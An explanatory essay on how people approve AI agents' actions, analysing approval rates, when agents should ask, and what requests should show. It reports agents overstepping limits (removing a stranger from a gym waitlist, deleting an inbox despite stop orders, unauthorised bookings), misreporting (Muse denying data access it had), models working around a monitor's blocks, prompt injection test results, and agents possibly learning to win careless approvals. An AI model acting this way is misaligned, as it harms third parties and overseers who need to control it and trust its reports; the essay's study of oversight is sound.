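In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) draw on the interviews to argue more broadly that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision needs, so people get worse at it the longer they do it. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and Passi also worked on the interviews, so the two papers are not independent. The next table separates what researchers have observed from what Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi infer.

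| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Experienced developers rely on plans and on passing tests | Data, from the 17 interviews |
| Developers lose touch with the code they have to review | Data, from the same interviews and developers' own accounts |
| Long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | Data on other tasks, such as colonoscopy and essay writing; argument where the claim concerns people who supervise agents |
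| Careless approvals can train agents to produce work that people approve without thinking | Argument, with no measurement |

Developers often train language models on people's reactions. If they count an approval as a sign of good work, a confident but wrong summary that nobody checks earns the same credit as a correct one. An agent could then become better at winning approval without becoming more accurate. It is not known whether this has happened in any current product.

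The claim that supervision wears people down would be easier to test. Researchers could compare how many errors of similar difficulty the same reviewers catch in their first month with an agent and a year later. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, but tiredness within one session is different from a lasting loss of skill.

### What a 93% approval rate proves

By default, Claude Code asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's later post on auto mode, from August 2026, puts the approval rate at 97%.

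Such numbers seem to show that people approve without reading. But a careful reviewer should also approve nearly everything if the agent is nearly always right. She refuses the errors she catches, which are a share e × d of all outputs, and the correct outputs she wrongly objects to, which are a share (1 − e) × f. She approves the rest:

approvals = 1 − e × d − (1 − e) × f

The following invented reviewers each get 1,000 requests from an agent that is wrong 5% of the time.

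| | Careful reviewer (d = 97%, f = 2%) | Careless reviewer (d = 33%, f = 5.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors she refuses | 48.5 | 16.5 |
| Errors she approves | 1.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct outputs she refuses | 19 | 52 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

The careless reviewer lets through 22 times as many errors, but the approval rate doesn't show it. She also refuses more correct outputs, because a person who skims will object to the wrong things, such as a price she misremembers or a name she doesn't recognise. Even somebody who caught no errors would have an approval rate of 93% if she refused about 7% of the correct outputs.

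When e is known, the approval rate puts an upper limit on d. A user catches an error by refusing the output, so e × d can't be larger than the share of outputs she refuses. If an agent is wrong 5% of the time and its user approves 97% of its requests, she catches at most 60% of the errors, even if all her refusals are justified. Anthropic gives no figure for e for Claude Code, and it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If only 1% of the prompts contained an error that mattered, the careful reviewer in the table would approve about 97% of them.

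The difference between 93% and 97% is just as hard to interpret. With the careful reviewer, the approval rate rises to 97% if the agent improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time. It also rises to 97% if the agent stays the same and the reviewer gets worse, with a d of 33% and an f of 1.4%. Per 1,000 requests, 0.3 errors get through in the first case and 33.5 in the second. A company that watched only the approval rate could mistake the second case for an improvement in its agent. The two figures may also cover different users or different versions of the product.

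A comparison by Anthropic suggests that people don't treat all requests alike. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented and 3% of its requests for individual permissions, so they evidently read many of the plans. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they catch a larger share of the errors in plans, because a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command, and many rejections may just mean that the user wanted something done differently.

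The approval rate also depends on what counts as a request. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who saw a security warning on two websites, left the first and visited the second nine times. Firefox could remember her decision about the second website, so it warned her there only once, and her click-through rate was 50%. Chrome warned her every time, so her rate was 90% for the same decisions. Claude Code users could also tell the agent to stop asking. According to Anthropic, 62% had either done that for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system) or used a mode that skips permission prompts. The approval rate leaves out the requests that these users had turned off.

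### Telling careful reviewers from careless ones

Refusals are a good place to start when checking a reviewer's work, because there are few of them. In the table, 72% of the careful reviewer's refusals were justified, compared with 24% of the careless reviewer's. If a reviewer goes back over her last twenty refusals and finds that the agent was right in fifteen, she has reason to worry about what she approved, unless the agent makes so few errors that most objections are bound to be mistaken.

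The errors that do damage are in the approved outputs, and finding them means comparing some of those outputs with the originals. A random sample of 100 approvals by the careless reviewer would contain three or four errors on average, with about a 3% chance of containing none. For the careful reviewer, about 85% of such samples would contain no errors. A direct way to measure d is to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewer catches.

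Mitchell and colleagues suggest several ways to judge a reviewer without redoing the work. They would look at whether she takes less and less time while her approval rate stays the same, and whether she takes longer over complicated requests than simple ones. They would also look at whether she disagrees with the agent less often as she gets tired, and whether she asks for more information when more is at stake. The paper does not test how well these signs separate good reviewers from bad ones.

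Each sign has an innocent explanation. People get faster at a task they know well, and they rightly disagree less with an agent that has improved. Asking for more information is also only limited evidence of careful checking, since some operators in Manzey's experiment opened the contradictory information and still accepted the wrong diagnosis. The signs are more convincing together. If a reviewer takes half as long per request as she used to, spends no longer on difficult requests and never opens the original, the agent's improvement is unlikely to explain all three.

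Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers in a workplace is a form of surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Employees who know they are being timed can also leave a request open while they do something else, in which case the times no longer show how long they spent checking. People who check their own agent's work don't have this problem. The household's bill payer could time herself on the next small bill and on the next payment to the builder. If she spends four seconds on each, that is better evidence of how she checks than her approval rate.

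## Which actions should wait for approval

Someone who spends four seconds reviewing every payment, large or small, may be getting more approval requests than she can read. She would get fewer if the agent carried out some actions without asking. To decide which ones, she or the agent's developer has to compare the harm her review could prevent with the time it takes.

### When a request is worth an interruption

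If the agent acts without asking, the average loss per action is e × L. If it asks first, the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, so the average loss falls to e × (1 − d) × L, but she also pays c for the check. The agent should therefore stop and ask when

e × L > e × (1 − d) × L + c

which simplifies to

e × d × L > c

This rule assumes that a caught error costs nothing to correct and that the reviewer never refuses a correct output.

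Suppose an agent picks the wrong flight 3% of the time, its user catches 60% of those mistakes when she checks, and a wrong ticket costs her $400. Asking for her approval before booking then saves her 0.03 × 0.6 × $400, or $7.20, on average. If checking takes a minute and her time is worth $0.50 a minute, the agent should ask. It should still ask if it made a tenth as many mistakes, because the average saving would be $0.72.

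By contrast, the agent should archive a newsletter without asking for approval. Suppose e and d are the same as before, and searching for a wrongly archived newsletter takes $1 worth of her time. An approval request then saves less than 2 cents, while even a five-second look at it uses about 4 cents of her time.

The smallest loss that justifies an approval request is c / (e × d). With these figures, that is about $28 for a one-minute check and $2.30 for a five-second one.

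The two simplifying assumptions matter only when a check saves about as much as it costs. Suppose the user needs ten minutes ($5) to fix each error she catches, and she also refuses 5% of the correct bookings, which wastes $2 of her time on each. Together these reduce the value of the flight check by about $0.19, but they would make an approval request for a $30 purchase cost slightly more than it saves.

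Even when a mistake could cause a large loss, asking for approval is only justified if the request can reveal the error. However expensive the ticket, the invented traveller would still have been booked for the wrong day if the request had given her only the agent's summary to compare with the flight.

A person who answers many requests may also pay less attention to each. Suppose a hundred needless newsletter requests cut d for the flight from 0.6 to 0.3, so that the flight check saves only $3.60 instead of $7.20. The newsletter requests take about $4.20 worth of the user's time and save at most $1.80. If they save the full $1.80, their direct net cost is about $2.40, which is less than the $3.60 lost on the flight check. She won't see that $3.60 loss if she judges each newsletter request by itself.

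Nobody has measured how many requests it takes to halve d for flights, but Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command less often late in a session.

### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Software designers had to make this comparison long before today's agents existed. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 Microsoft Research paper by Horvitz, describes LookOut, a program that scheduled meetings from email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to make an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask her, or open her calendar and fill in an appointment for her to edit and save.

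Each option has one value if she wants an appointment and another if she doesn't. Horvitz puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1 and weights them by the probability, p, that she wants one:

expected value = p × value if wanted + (1 − p) × value if unwanted

The program should choose the option with the highest expected value. The values in this table are invented.

| Option | She wants an appointment | She does not |
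|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.4 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if p is below 33%, ask if it is between 33% and 75%, and act if it is higher. Asking is best in the middle range because a needless question annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment does, and a useful question takes her only a moment to answer. If an unwanted action were worse, with a value of 0 instead of 0.4, p would need to reach 87.5% before LookOut should act.

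According to Horvitz, these thresholds depend on the user's attention. An unwanted action bothers her more when she is concentrating on something else, so the program should be surer before it acts. But if she is in a hurry, she loses more when the program leaves the work to her, so it should act more readily. A busy person is often both concentrating and in a hurry, which may be why people complain about agents that interrupt them as well as agents that act without asking. LookOut let its users set the two thresholds.

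When LookOut could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the most relevant week or month and let the user choose. An agent can likewise leave an email as a draft or fill in a booking form without paying. If the user ignored a question from LookOut, the program withdrew it and did nothing. Doing nothing is also a sensible default for an agent whose request goes unanswered, although a fare may rise while it waits.

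LookOut had to estimate whether the user wanted help at all. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight clearly wants help, but the agent may choose the wrong flight. A LookOut user knows whether she wants an appointment, so she can reliably answer a question about it. Someone approving a flight may not know whether it is right until she has checked it, so d matters much more for agents. A wrong guess by LookOut also did little harm, because it left only an unsaved appointment on the screen.

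### Signs of a large loss

An agent usually can't calculate L, because it doesn't know how much a missed meeting would harm its user. Developers can instead consider whether someone can undo the action, whether it affects other people and whether it discloses private data. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), a safety report on an early browser agent, describes ranking tasks and actions by how much they could harm the user or others and by how easily someone could reverse the outcome.

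Being able to undo an action reduces L only if somebody notices the error in time. Suppose the traveller can cancel her $400 ticket without charge for a day, cancelling takes $5 worth of effort, and she has a 70% chance of noticing a mistake by then. Her average loss from a wrong ticket is 0.7 × $5 + 0.3 × $400, or about $124. Asking for her approval before the purchase would still save about $2.20, which is more than the $0.50 cost of asking. An undo window for email also helps only if someone spots the mistake before the window closes.

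OpenAI's test of Operator shows that reversibility is hard to judge from the type of action. The company gave the agent 100 everyday tasks before adding safeguards and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A person could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were an email to the wrong recipient, a wrong food order, a medication reminder with the wrong date and two cases in which the agent removed labels from many emails at once.

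An action that is easy to undo may still need approval, because the user may not notice a mistake in time. A reminder takes seconds to correct, but a user who relies on it to keep track of the date may not notice an error until she has missed a dose. The number of items affected also matters. A label is easy to put back on one email but not on hundreds, especially if nobody remembers which ones had it, so a person should judge the size of the whole operation as well as the single step. If an agent is about to archive 200 newsletters, one request for the whole batch could save up to $3.60, using the earlier figures, and the user would need perhaps a minute to check the list. Two hundred separate requests would cost more than they saved.

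Effects on other people need separate attention because the user may not bear the loss. If the estimated loss includes only the user's own money and time, taking a stranger's place in a queue appears harmless. The user also can't consent for the stranger. It makes sense for an agent to ask for approval before sending an email that may inconvenience a colleague, but it should refuse to cancel a stranger's reservation even if its user would click "approve".

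Disclosing private data is hard to undo because nobody can make the recipient forget it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the example of an agent that types personal information into an online form when the user didn't expect to share it. Disclosure can happen well before a payment. An agent that has read a traveller's mailbox might mention her knee operation when it asks a hotel for a room near the lift. It may ask for her approval only when it is ready to pay, after the hotel has already received the message.

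Hostile web pages make such disclosures more likely. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a page or message to make an agent do something its user didn't ask for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan, which used 1,810 selected attacks. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance that at least one succeeded was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users are likely to meet much less determined attackers, but these results are a reason to assume a higher e after an agent has read pages from strangers.

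The following table applies these considerations to some everyday actions.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Effect on others or on privacy | Should the agent wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive one newsletter | Yes, in seconds | None | No |
| Save a reply as a draft | Yes | None until someone sends it | No |
| Set a medication reminder | Yes, if the user notices | None | Yes |
| Permanently delete 2,000 old emails | No | May destroy records that others need | Yes |
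| Share a folder with an outsider | Only partly, because copies may remain | Discloses the contents | Yes |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | No | Discloses personal and payment details | Yes |
| Cancel a stranger's reservation | Perhaps not | The stranger loses a place | It should refuse |

### Developers' rules on asking

OpenAI's 2025 rules divide actions similarly. Operator could browse freely, but had to ask before it completed a purchase, sent an email or deleted a calendar event. On sensitive websites such as email services, it paused if the user became inactive or left the page. It refused to trade stocks and, in its early release, to carry out banking transactions. ChatGPT agent, which followed in July 2025, still asked before making purchases or sending emails, and refused to transfer money between accounts.

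According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to follow the company's rules for high-risk actions, along with a confirmation policy that developers can change. Two products that use the same model may therefore ask for approval at different points, so users can't tell from the model's name when an agent will ask. The policy for GPT-6 Astra requires approval before purchases and "certain communications", so it may not cover every email.

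Anthropic and Google also let people adjust when their programming agents ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that Claude Code users could replace some of its default requests with rules that allow or forbid particular actions. They could also confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can work without asking. Google's Gemini CLI has a restricted mode that asks before every action, and its users can write rules that depend on the details of a command. These descriptions date from April 2026, before Claude Code's automated check became the default.

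Asking before every action is simple and needs no estimate of L, but needless requests burden the user in ways that are easy to overlook. A sandbox reduces that burden by limiting what an error can damage, so the agent can ask less often. Wang and colleagues report that Anthropic found sandboxing cut Claude Code's requests by 84%. A sandbox is less useful for booking a flight or sending an email, because those actions have to take effect outside it.

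Wang and colleagues surveyed 21 production systems, including programming tools, agents that use a computer and business platforms. Of these, 15 ask for approval while the agent is running, 16 let people limit which tools, files or websites the agent can reach, and 14 let people write rules for the agent. The survey relied on public documentation, so it doesn't show how many people leave these features switched on.

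The researchers go too far when they treat this agreement among companies as evidence that human participation is more reliable than any automated alternative. A company may add an approval button because it is cheap to build, or because it moves responsibility for a mistake to the user. If people approve most errors anyway, the button's popularity is poor evidence that it protects them. But another of the researchers' arguments doesn't depend on what companies do. Only the user knows some of the information an agent needs, such as whether she would accept an overnight connection, so even a much better model would have to ask her or guess.

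Wang and colleagues also say that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. But companies are leaving more of that decision to models. Anthropic has its automated check, and OpenAI's programming agent Codex can use a second model to review certain commands and block unsafe ones.

### How often agents ask when they should

OpenAI tests whether its models follow these rules by giving them tasks that require them to ask for approval and counting how often they do. The next table shows the results from three of its system cards.

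| Model or product | All actions that require a request | Payments | High-stakes messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | 92% | No figure | No figure |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 91.0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |

The Operator figure comes from 607 tasks in 20 categories. OpenAI says the 91.0% for ChatGPT agent is an underestimate because many apparent failures were scoring mistakes. The 94% for GPT-5.5 comes from a separate category of general confirmations. The tests may also have changed between cards, so the small differences between rows don't show a trend.

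The agents ask for approval most reliably when the stakes are highest. But if the test reflects normal use, a 98% rate means that an agent sending 100 important messages would send two without asking. Those two may contain no errors, but nobody could check them before they were sent.

An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on these rates, but it would wear out its user. The tables don't report how often the models asked when they didn't need to, so a higher rate could come from better judgement or just from asking more often.

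How often an agent asks for approval doesn't measure how often users catch its mistakes. OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%, which is close to the rate at which Operator asked. That reduction is plausible only if users catch nearly every error in the requests they see. The share of errors that requests prevent is the rate at which the agent asks multiplied by the share of errors users catch when asked. If users catch 60% of errors, an agent that asks 92% of the time prevents about 55% of them.

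The GPT-6 Astra card also counts unintended outcomes. OpenAI gave its models tasks in email, messaging, web browsing and other workplace applications, with and without instructions about when to ask. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items, so these figures don't show how often agents fail in everyday use.

| Model and outcome | Without the confirmation policy | With the policy |
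|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, all unintended outcomes | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, all unintended outcomes | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |

The policy prevented almost 11 unintended outcomes per 100 tasks for Sol and fewer than one for Astra. This fits the rule, since a request saves less when e is low. Companies can reasonably let a better model ask less often about small matters. But the policy cut even Astra's unauthorised transactions by more than a third, so there is still a case for asking before a payment.

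Asking for approval didn't reduce every kind of harm. Astra disclosed data it should not have in 4.3% of the relevant tests without the policy and 4.5% with it. The difference is too small to show that the policy made disclosures more common, but there is no sign that it helped. This may be because an agent recognises a payment more easily than a disclosure, which can happen when it fills in a form or quotes an earlier email.

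### Agents that went ahead

Agents outside these tests have also acted when they should have waited. In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported a case involving a man named Andrew, who was running the open-source agent program OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude. Gupta (2026), in *Melbourne gym hack shows what happens when AI agents meet weak security*, identifies him as a Melbourne man. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, and other journalists relay ABC's account, so their articles do not independently confirm it.

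According to NDTV, Andrew worked for a company that sells AI products and wanted a place in one of his gym's popular morning classes. The agent found a way to book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class later that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

The Indian Express' *OpenClaw AI agent asked to book gym class ends up hacking system* reports that Andrew asked the agent what was possible, but it removed the person at the top of the list as part of a test of the booking software and told him afterwards. Andrew moved up to third place. When he told the agent to undo the removal, it replied that it could not restore the other person's place.

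The agent should have asked for Andrew's approval before removing the stranger from the waiting list, because the removal harmed someone else and the agent had no way to reverse it. A rule that covered only payments and emails would not have required approval for this. Nor would a rule based on Andrew's own losses, since he gained a place and the stranger lost one. Asking would have protected the stranger only if Andrew had refused. He probably would have, since he was alarmed by what happened, but another user might not.

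*An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (Bonk, 2026) mentions another case, in which an agent deleted a Meta executive's inbox despite orders to stop. Deleting an inbox is a series of small actions, so even if the agent obeys an order to stop, the order may come too late for many of the emails.

An instruction in a chat works only if the agent follows it. Wang and colleagues make the same point about written rules that an agent reads along with its other instructions. With a permission setting, ordinary software can block an action regardless of the model's output. But the most reliable limits often require technical skill to set up, while most people can write "ask me first" in a chat.

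Refusing an action only works if the agent accepts the refusal. OpenAI tested this in Codex, where a second model reviews the agent's commands. After that model blocked an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a separate test with warnings such as "access denied", Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped the agents. A person who refuses a flight because it is too expensive should still check that the agent hasn't bought a different one.

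Newer models may not be better at staying within their authorised scope. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its scope in the company's tests.

People can also weaken their own limits over time. Many agents offer an "always allow" button, and Wang and colleagues found that users rarely narrow a permission once they have widened it. Suppose someone clicks it in March because her agent keeps asking for approval to send short notes to a colleague. The permission covers all email, so in June the agent emails a client the wrong arrival time without asking. She could have allowed messages to that one colleague and still required approval for everyone else.

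## What an approval request should show

When an agent stops for approval, the person usually sees a short message and two buttons. If the message contains only the agent's summary of the invented trip, the traveller cannot spot the wrong day. If it contains everything the agent read and did, she may stop reading before she reaches the right day.

### Errors that survived a full record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an experimental Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. Its screen shows the plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once.

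| Task | Attempts that ended wrong | A typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 1 of 9 | The cart lacked an item that the log listed |
| List all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the examples |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a price it could not find |

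These figures are for the person and the agent together, so an attempt counts as wrong only if the person let the error stand. The researchers picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so the figures don't measure how often the agent fails in normal use, but they show that many errors can remain even when people have a detailed record. Participants found the record long and repetitive, and hard to return to after working on something else.

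In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the youth price in six attempts. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay less. Two participants noticed that assumption, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching then.

An estimated price looks like any other price. The agent's assumption about residency came from a box it left unticked. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that the agent made the opposite assumption for the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page. The agent seems to have done whatever was easier on each website. A list of its actions won't show this choice, because the list doesn't include boxes the agent left alone.

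### Why an agent's own account is weak evidence

The one failed pizza order had a different cause. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries, and the log listed three items in the cart, but the browser showed only two. The participant believed the log. A log entry may describe what an agent tried to do, so if a click fails, the log can list an item that the restaurant's website never added to the cart.

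An agent's explanations can also be wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* reports that in 2026 Jason Aten, a writer for *Inc.*, was trying out Meta's new agent, Muse, when it suggested an article based on a private text conversation. When he asked how it knew about this, Muse replied that it could read incoming notifications on his Mac but had no access to his chat histories. Aten then found that Muse was copying his Messages database and had reached row 187,462.

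That discovery doesn't prove where the article idea came from. Muse may have picked it up from a notification, and nobody has established how it got into the database. But its assurance about the chat histories was wrong, and Aten found that out only because he checked the computer's files instead of asking Muse again.

Sometimes an agent reports something that never happened. The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent* carries a Reuters investigation in which Meta employees said Muse had sent them messages about product orders they had not placed. Meta called the cases isolated and said that many of the messages people had taken for account mix-ups were hallucinations, details the model had made up. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*, another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without authorisation.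 These are employees' own reports, and they don't establish how often such things happen. But whether an agent mentions a purchase is poor evidence of whether the purchase was made.

The language model that fills in a form often writes the approval request too, so if it has confused two flights, it may describe one and select the other. Ordinary software can prevent this mismatch by copying the date and price from the airline's checkout page into the request. The agent's description can still help the person find the right page or message, as long as they then read the original.

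### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. The second explained the answer in a paragraph, with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, then the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium, one assumption might be that the family would bring no guests.

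Twelve participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether finished answers were correct. They could still open the full record.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

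The specification did best but took longest. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display had its own tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. The times include thinking aloud, which people don't normally do at work.

Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart of the invented trip would look just as reasonable, because the mistake is in one value that passes through every step.

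Citations have a different weakness, which is that people may trust a wrong answer because it comes with evidence. Several participants did this, and one pointed out that people who follow an agent's citations retrace the agent's steps. If the traveller's agent had to cite its source for "Tuesday", it could link to the client's original invitation and quote it accurately, even though the day has since changed.

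Participants liked the list of assumptions because it showed what else the agent could have done. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One preferred the specification because the other two displays gave an impression of confidence "when there really wasn't any". But some found the specification hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full record more often than with the other displays.

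### Faster, and more confident when wrong

For the third study, the researchers linked the specification to the full record, so that clicking a requirement opened the matching text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the original. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

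The study reports its results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a slight correction for small samples. People who correctly identified an error took 271 seconds on average with the original display and 230 seconds with the new one. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is about two-thirds of it, or g = −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means people were faster with the new display. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

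Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the original display and 37 of 48 with the new one (g = 0.18). The first two rows of the next table show what kind of mistakes they made, worked out from the published averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
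| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

So d was 54% with both displays, and the whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer wrong refusals. The time saved over all answers was only 12 seconds.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer were much less confident than people who accepted a right one. That doubt was useful because someone unsure can look again before paying. With the new display, the difference disappeared, and confidence among people who missed an error rose by 1.18 points (g = 0.85).

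The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent claimed to have met it, even if it had not. A real product that let the agent grade itself would have the same fault. In the invented trip, "flight is on the day of the meeting" would get a tick.

Twelve people are too few to settle any of these questions. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For accuracy, it runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new display could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. For the time taken to find an error, it runs from about −1.54 to 0.12, which includes zero, meaning no effect. For confidence after a missed error, it runs from 0.01 to 1.88, which only just excludes zero.

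That last result is the only one of the study's nine effects whose interval excludes zero. If the displays made no difference and the nine results were independent, there would be about a 37% chance that at least one interval excluded zero. The comparison is based on 11 missed errors per display, some of which were probably missed by the same people. The result is weak evidence that this design causes false confidence, but it is a reason to test any new design for it.

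The participants were again employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. They had about five minutes per answer and unrestricted use of a browser, and many did the task themselves. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have made accuracy more similar across the displays. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life, where a display that guides them could have a larger effect, good or bad.

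### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Researchers who study AI explanations often argue that an explanation helps people catch errors only when it makes checking easier. People then have a reason to compare the answer with the evidence. If verifying the explanation takes as long as doing the original task, they will probably accept the explanation or ignore it.

Including the source message in an approval request can make a check worthwhile. Suppose a traveller believes that her agent gets the day of a meeting wrong once in 500 trips, and a wrong ticket costs her $400. If reading the email thread would always reveal the error, checking saves her $0.80 per trip on average. Finding and reading the thread takes two minutes, which costs her $1 if her time is worth $0.50 a minute, so she would be right not to check. If the request already contains the client's latest message, reading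 it takes 15 seconds and costs about $0.13, so the check is worth making even though the agent's error rate is the same.

A paragraph about why the agent chose the flight doesn't help the person approving it check the booking any faster. It takes time to read, and she would still have to open the thread to learn whether "Tuesday" is right. Each line of a request should therefore let her check something more quickly than she could without it.

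Making checks easier can also draw attention to the wrong place. In the third study, participants often checked the arithmetic, or whether a screenshot matched the text, because those checks were easy and had a clear answer, and they missed an error elsewhere. If an agent shows its calculation for the aquarium passes, it may lead people to confirm the multiplication when the doubtful figure is the youth price. A request should make it easier to check the value most likely to be wrong, even if another value is easier to explain.

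### Status, commands and confidence

Aircraft designers have faced a similar choice between telling pilots what is happening and telling them what to do. In a simulator experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft using either a status display, which showed where the ice was, or a command display, which recommended how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display.

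One possible reason is that a pilot who reads a status report still has to decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that the report doesn't fit how the aircraft is behaving. But a later attempt to replicate the advantage of status displays failed, so that advantage is not a firm basis for a design rule. An approval request also has to propose something, but it can put the facts above the proposal, so that the traveller reads "flight on Tuesday, client's latest message mentions Wednesday" before she reaches the button.

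McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested the effect of showing confidence in the same kind of simulation. They told one group of pilots only how reliable their icing aid was overall, which doesn't help a pilot decide when to doubt it. They showed another group how confident the aid was from moment to moment, and that group had fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

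A confidence score is useful only if it falls when errors become more likely. A language model that has overlooked a message may report as much confidence as one that has read it, so showing "95% sure" beside a flight booking could make the person less likely to catch a mistake. It is safer to show the reason for doubt, such as two messages that give different days or a price the agent couldn't find, because the person can check that reason but not a percentage.

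### What belongs in the request

The request should start with the exact values the agent is about to submit, copied from the system of record. A flight that hasn't been bought has no reservation to copy from, so the request should show the date, times, airports, passenger's name and total price from the airline's checkout page. For a message, it should show the full text and every recipient. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* describes a chief executive whose agent posted his bank balances to his company's Slack because it had confused chat groups with similar names. The agent had read-only access to his accounts, but this couldn't prevent it from sharing what it read. A request that listed the recipient as "House, 14 members, all employees" would probably have alerted him, though the name "House" alone might not have.

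Approval should also apply only to those values. If the fare rises while the request is pending, the agent should ask again. Mastercard's system would similarly have refused a payment that did not match the customer's approval.

The request should next show any differences from what the user asked for. If she set a limit of $350 and the flight costs $400, software can compare the two numbers and put the difference at the top. This works only for details she specified. She asked for a flight on the day of the meeting without naming the day, so software has no stated day to compare with "Tuesday". The agent inferred the day, so the request should list it among the assumptions.

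An approval request should list the assumptions that would change the booking if they were wrong and that the user can quickly confirm or correct. These include choices a website made by default, such as one adult and no checked bag. The request can't list every assumption, such as that the airport will be open. Mint also describes the case of Annica Benning, whose agent booked her a restaurant table for an evening when she had other plans, although it had information about them. A request that showed her calendar for that evening would have revealed the clash, and she could have refused the booking before risking a no-show fee of $50 a person.

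An agent can only list assumptions that it recognises. If it never noticed the client's last message, it won't report any doubt about the day. The request therefore needs some evidence that the agent did not select. A simple program can find the newest message in a thread by its date and copy it into the request, whether or not the agent read the thread correctly. Sometimes that message will be a useless "Thanks!", and the traveller will lose a second or two and may need to open the thread.

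The last item is what the user cannot undo, with the deadline if there is one. "This action may be irreversible" is too vague to help. From "You can cancel free of charge until 6 pm tomorrow, then you lose the full fare", she can judge how much care the decision needs and how long she has to notice a mistake.

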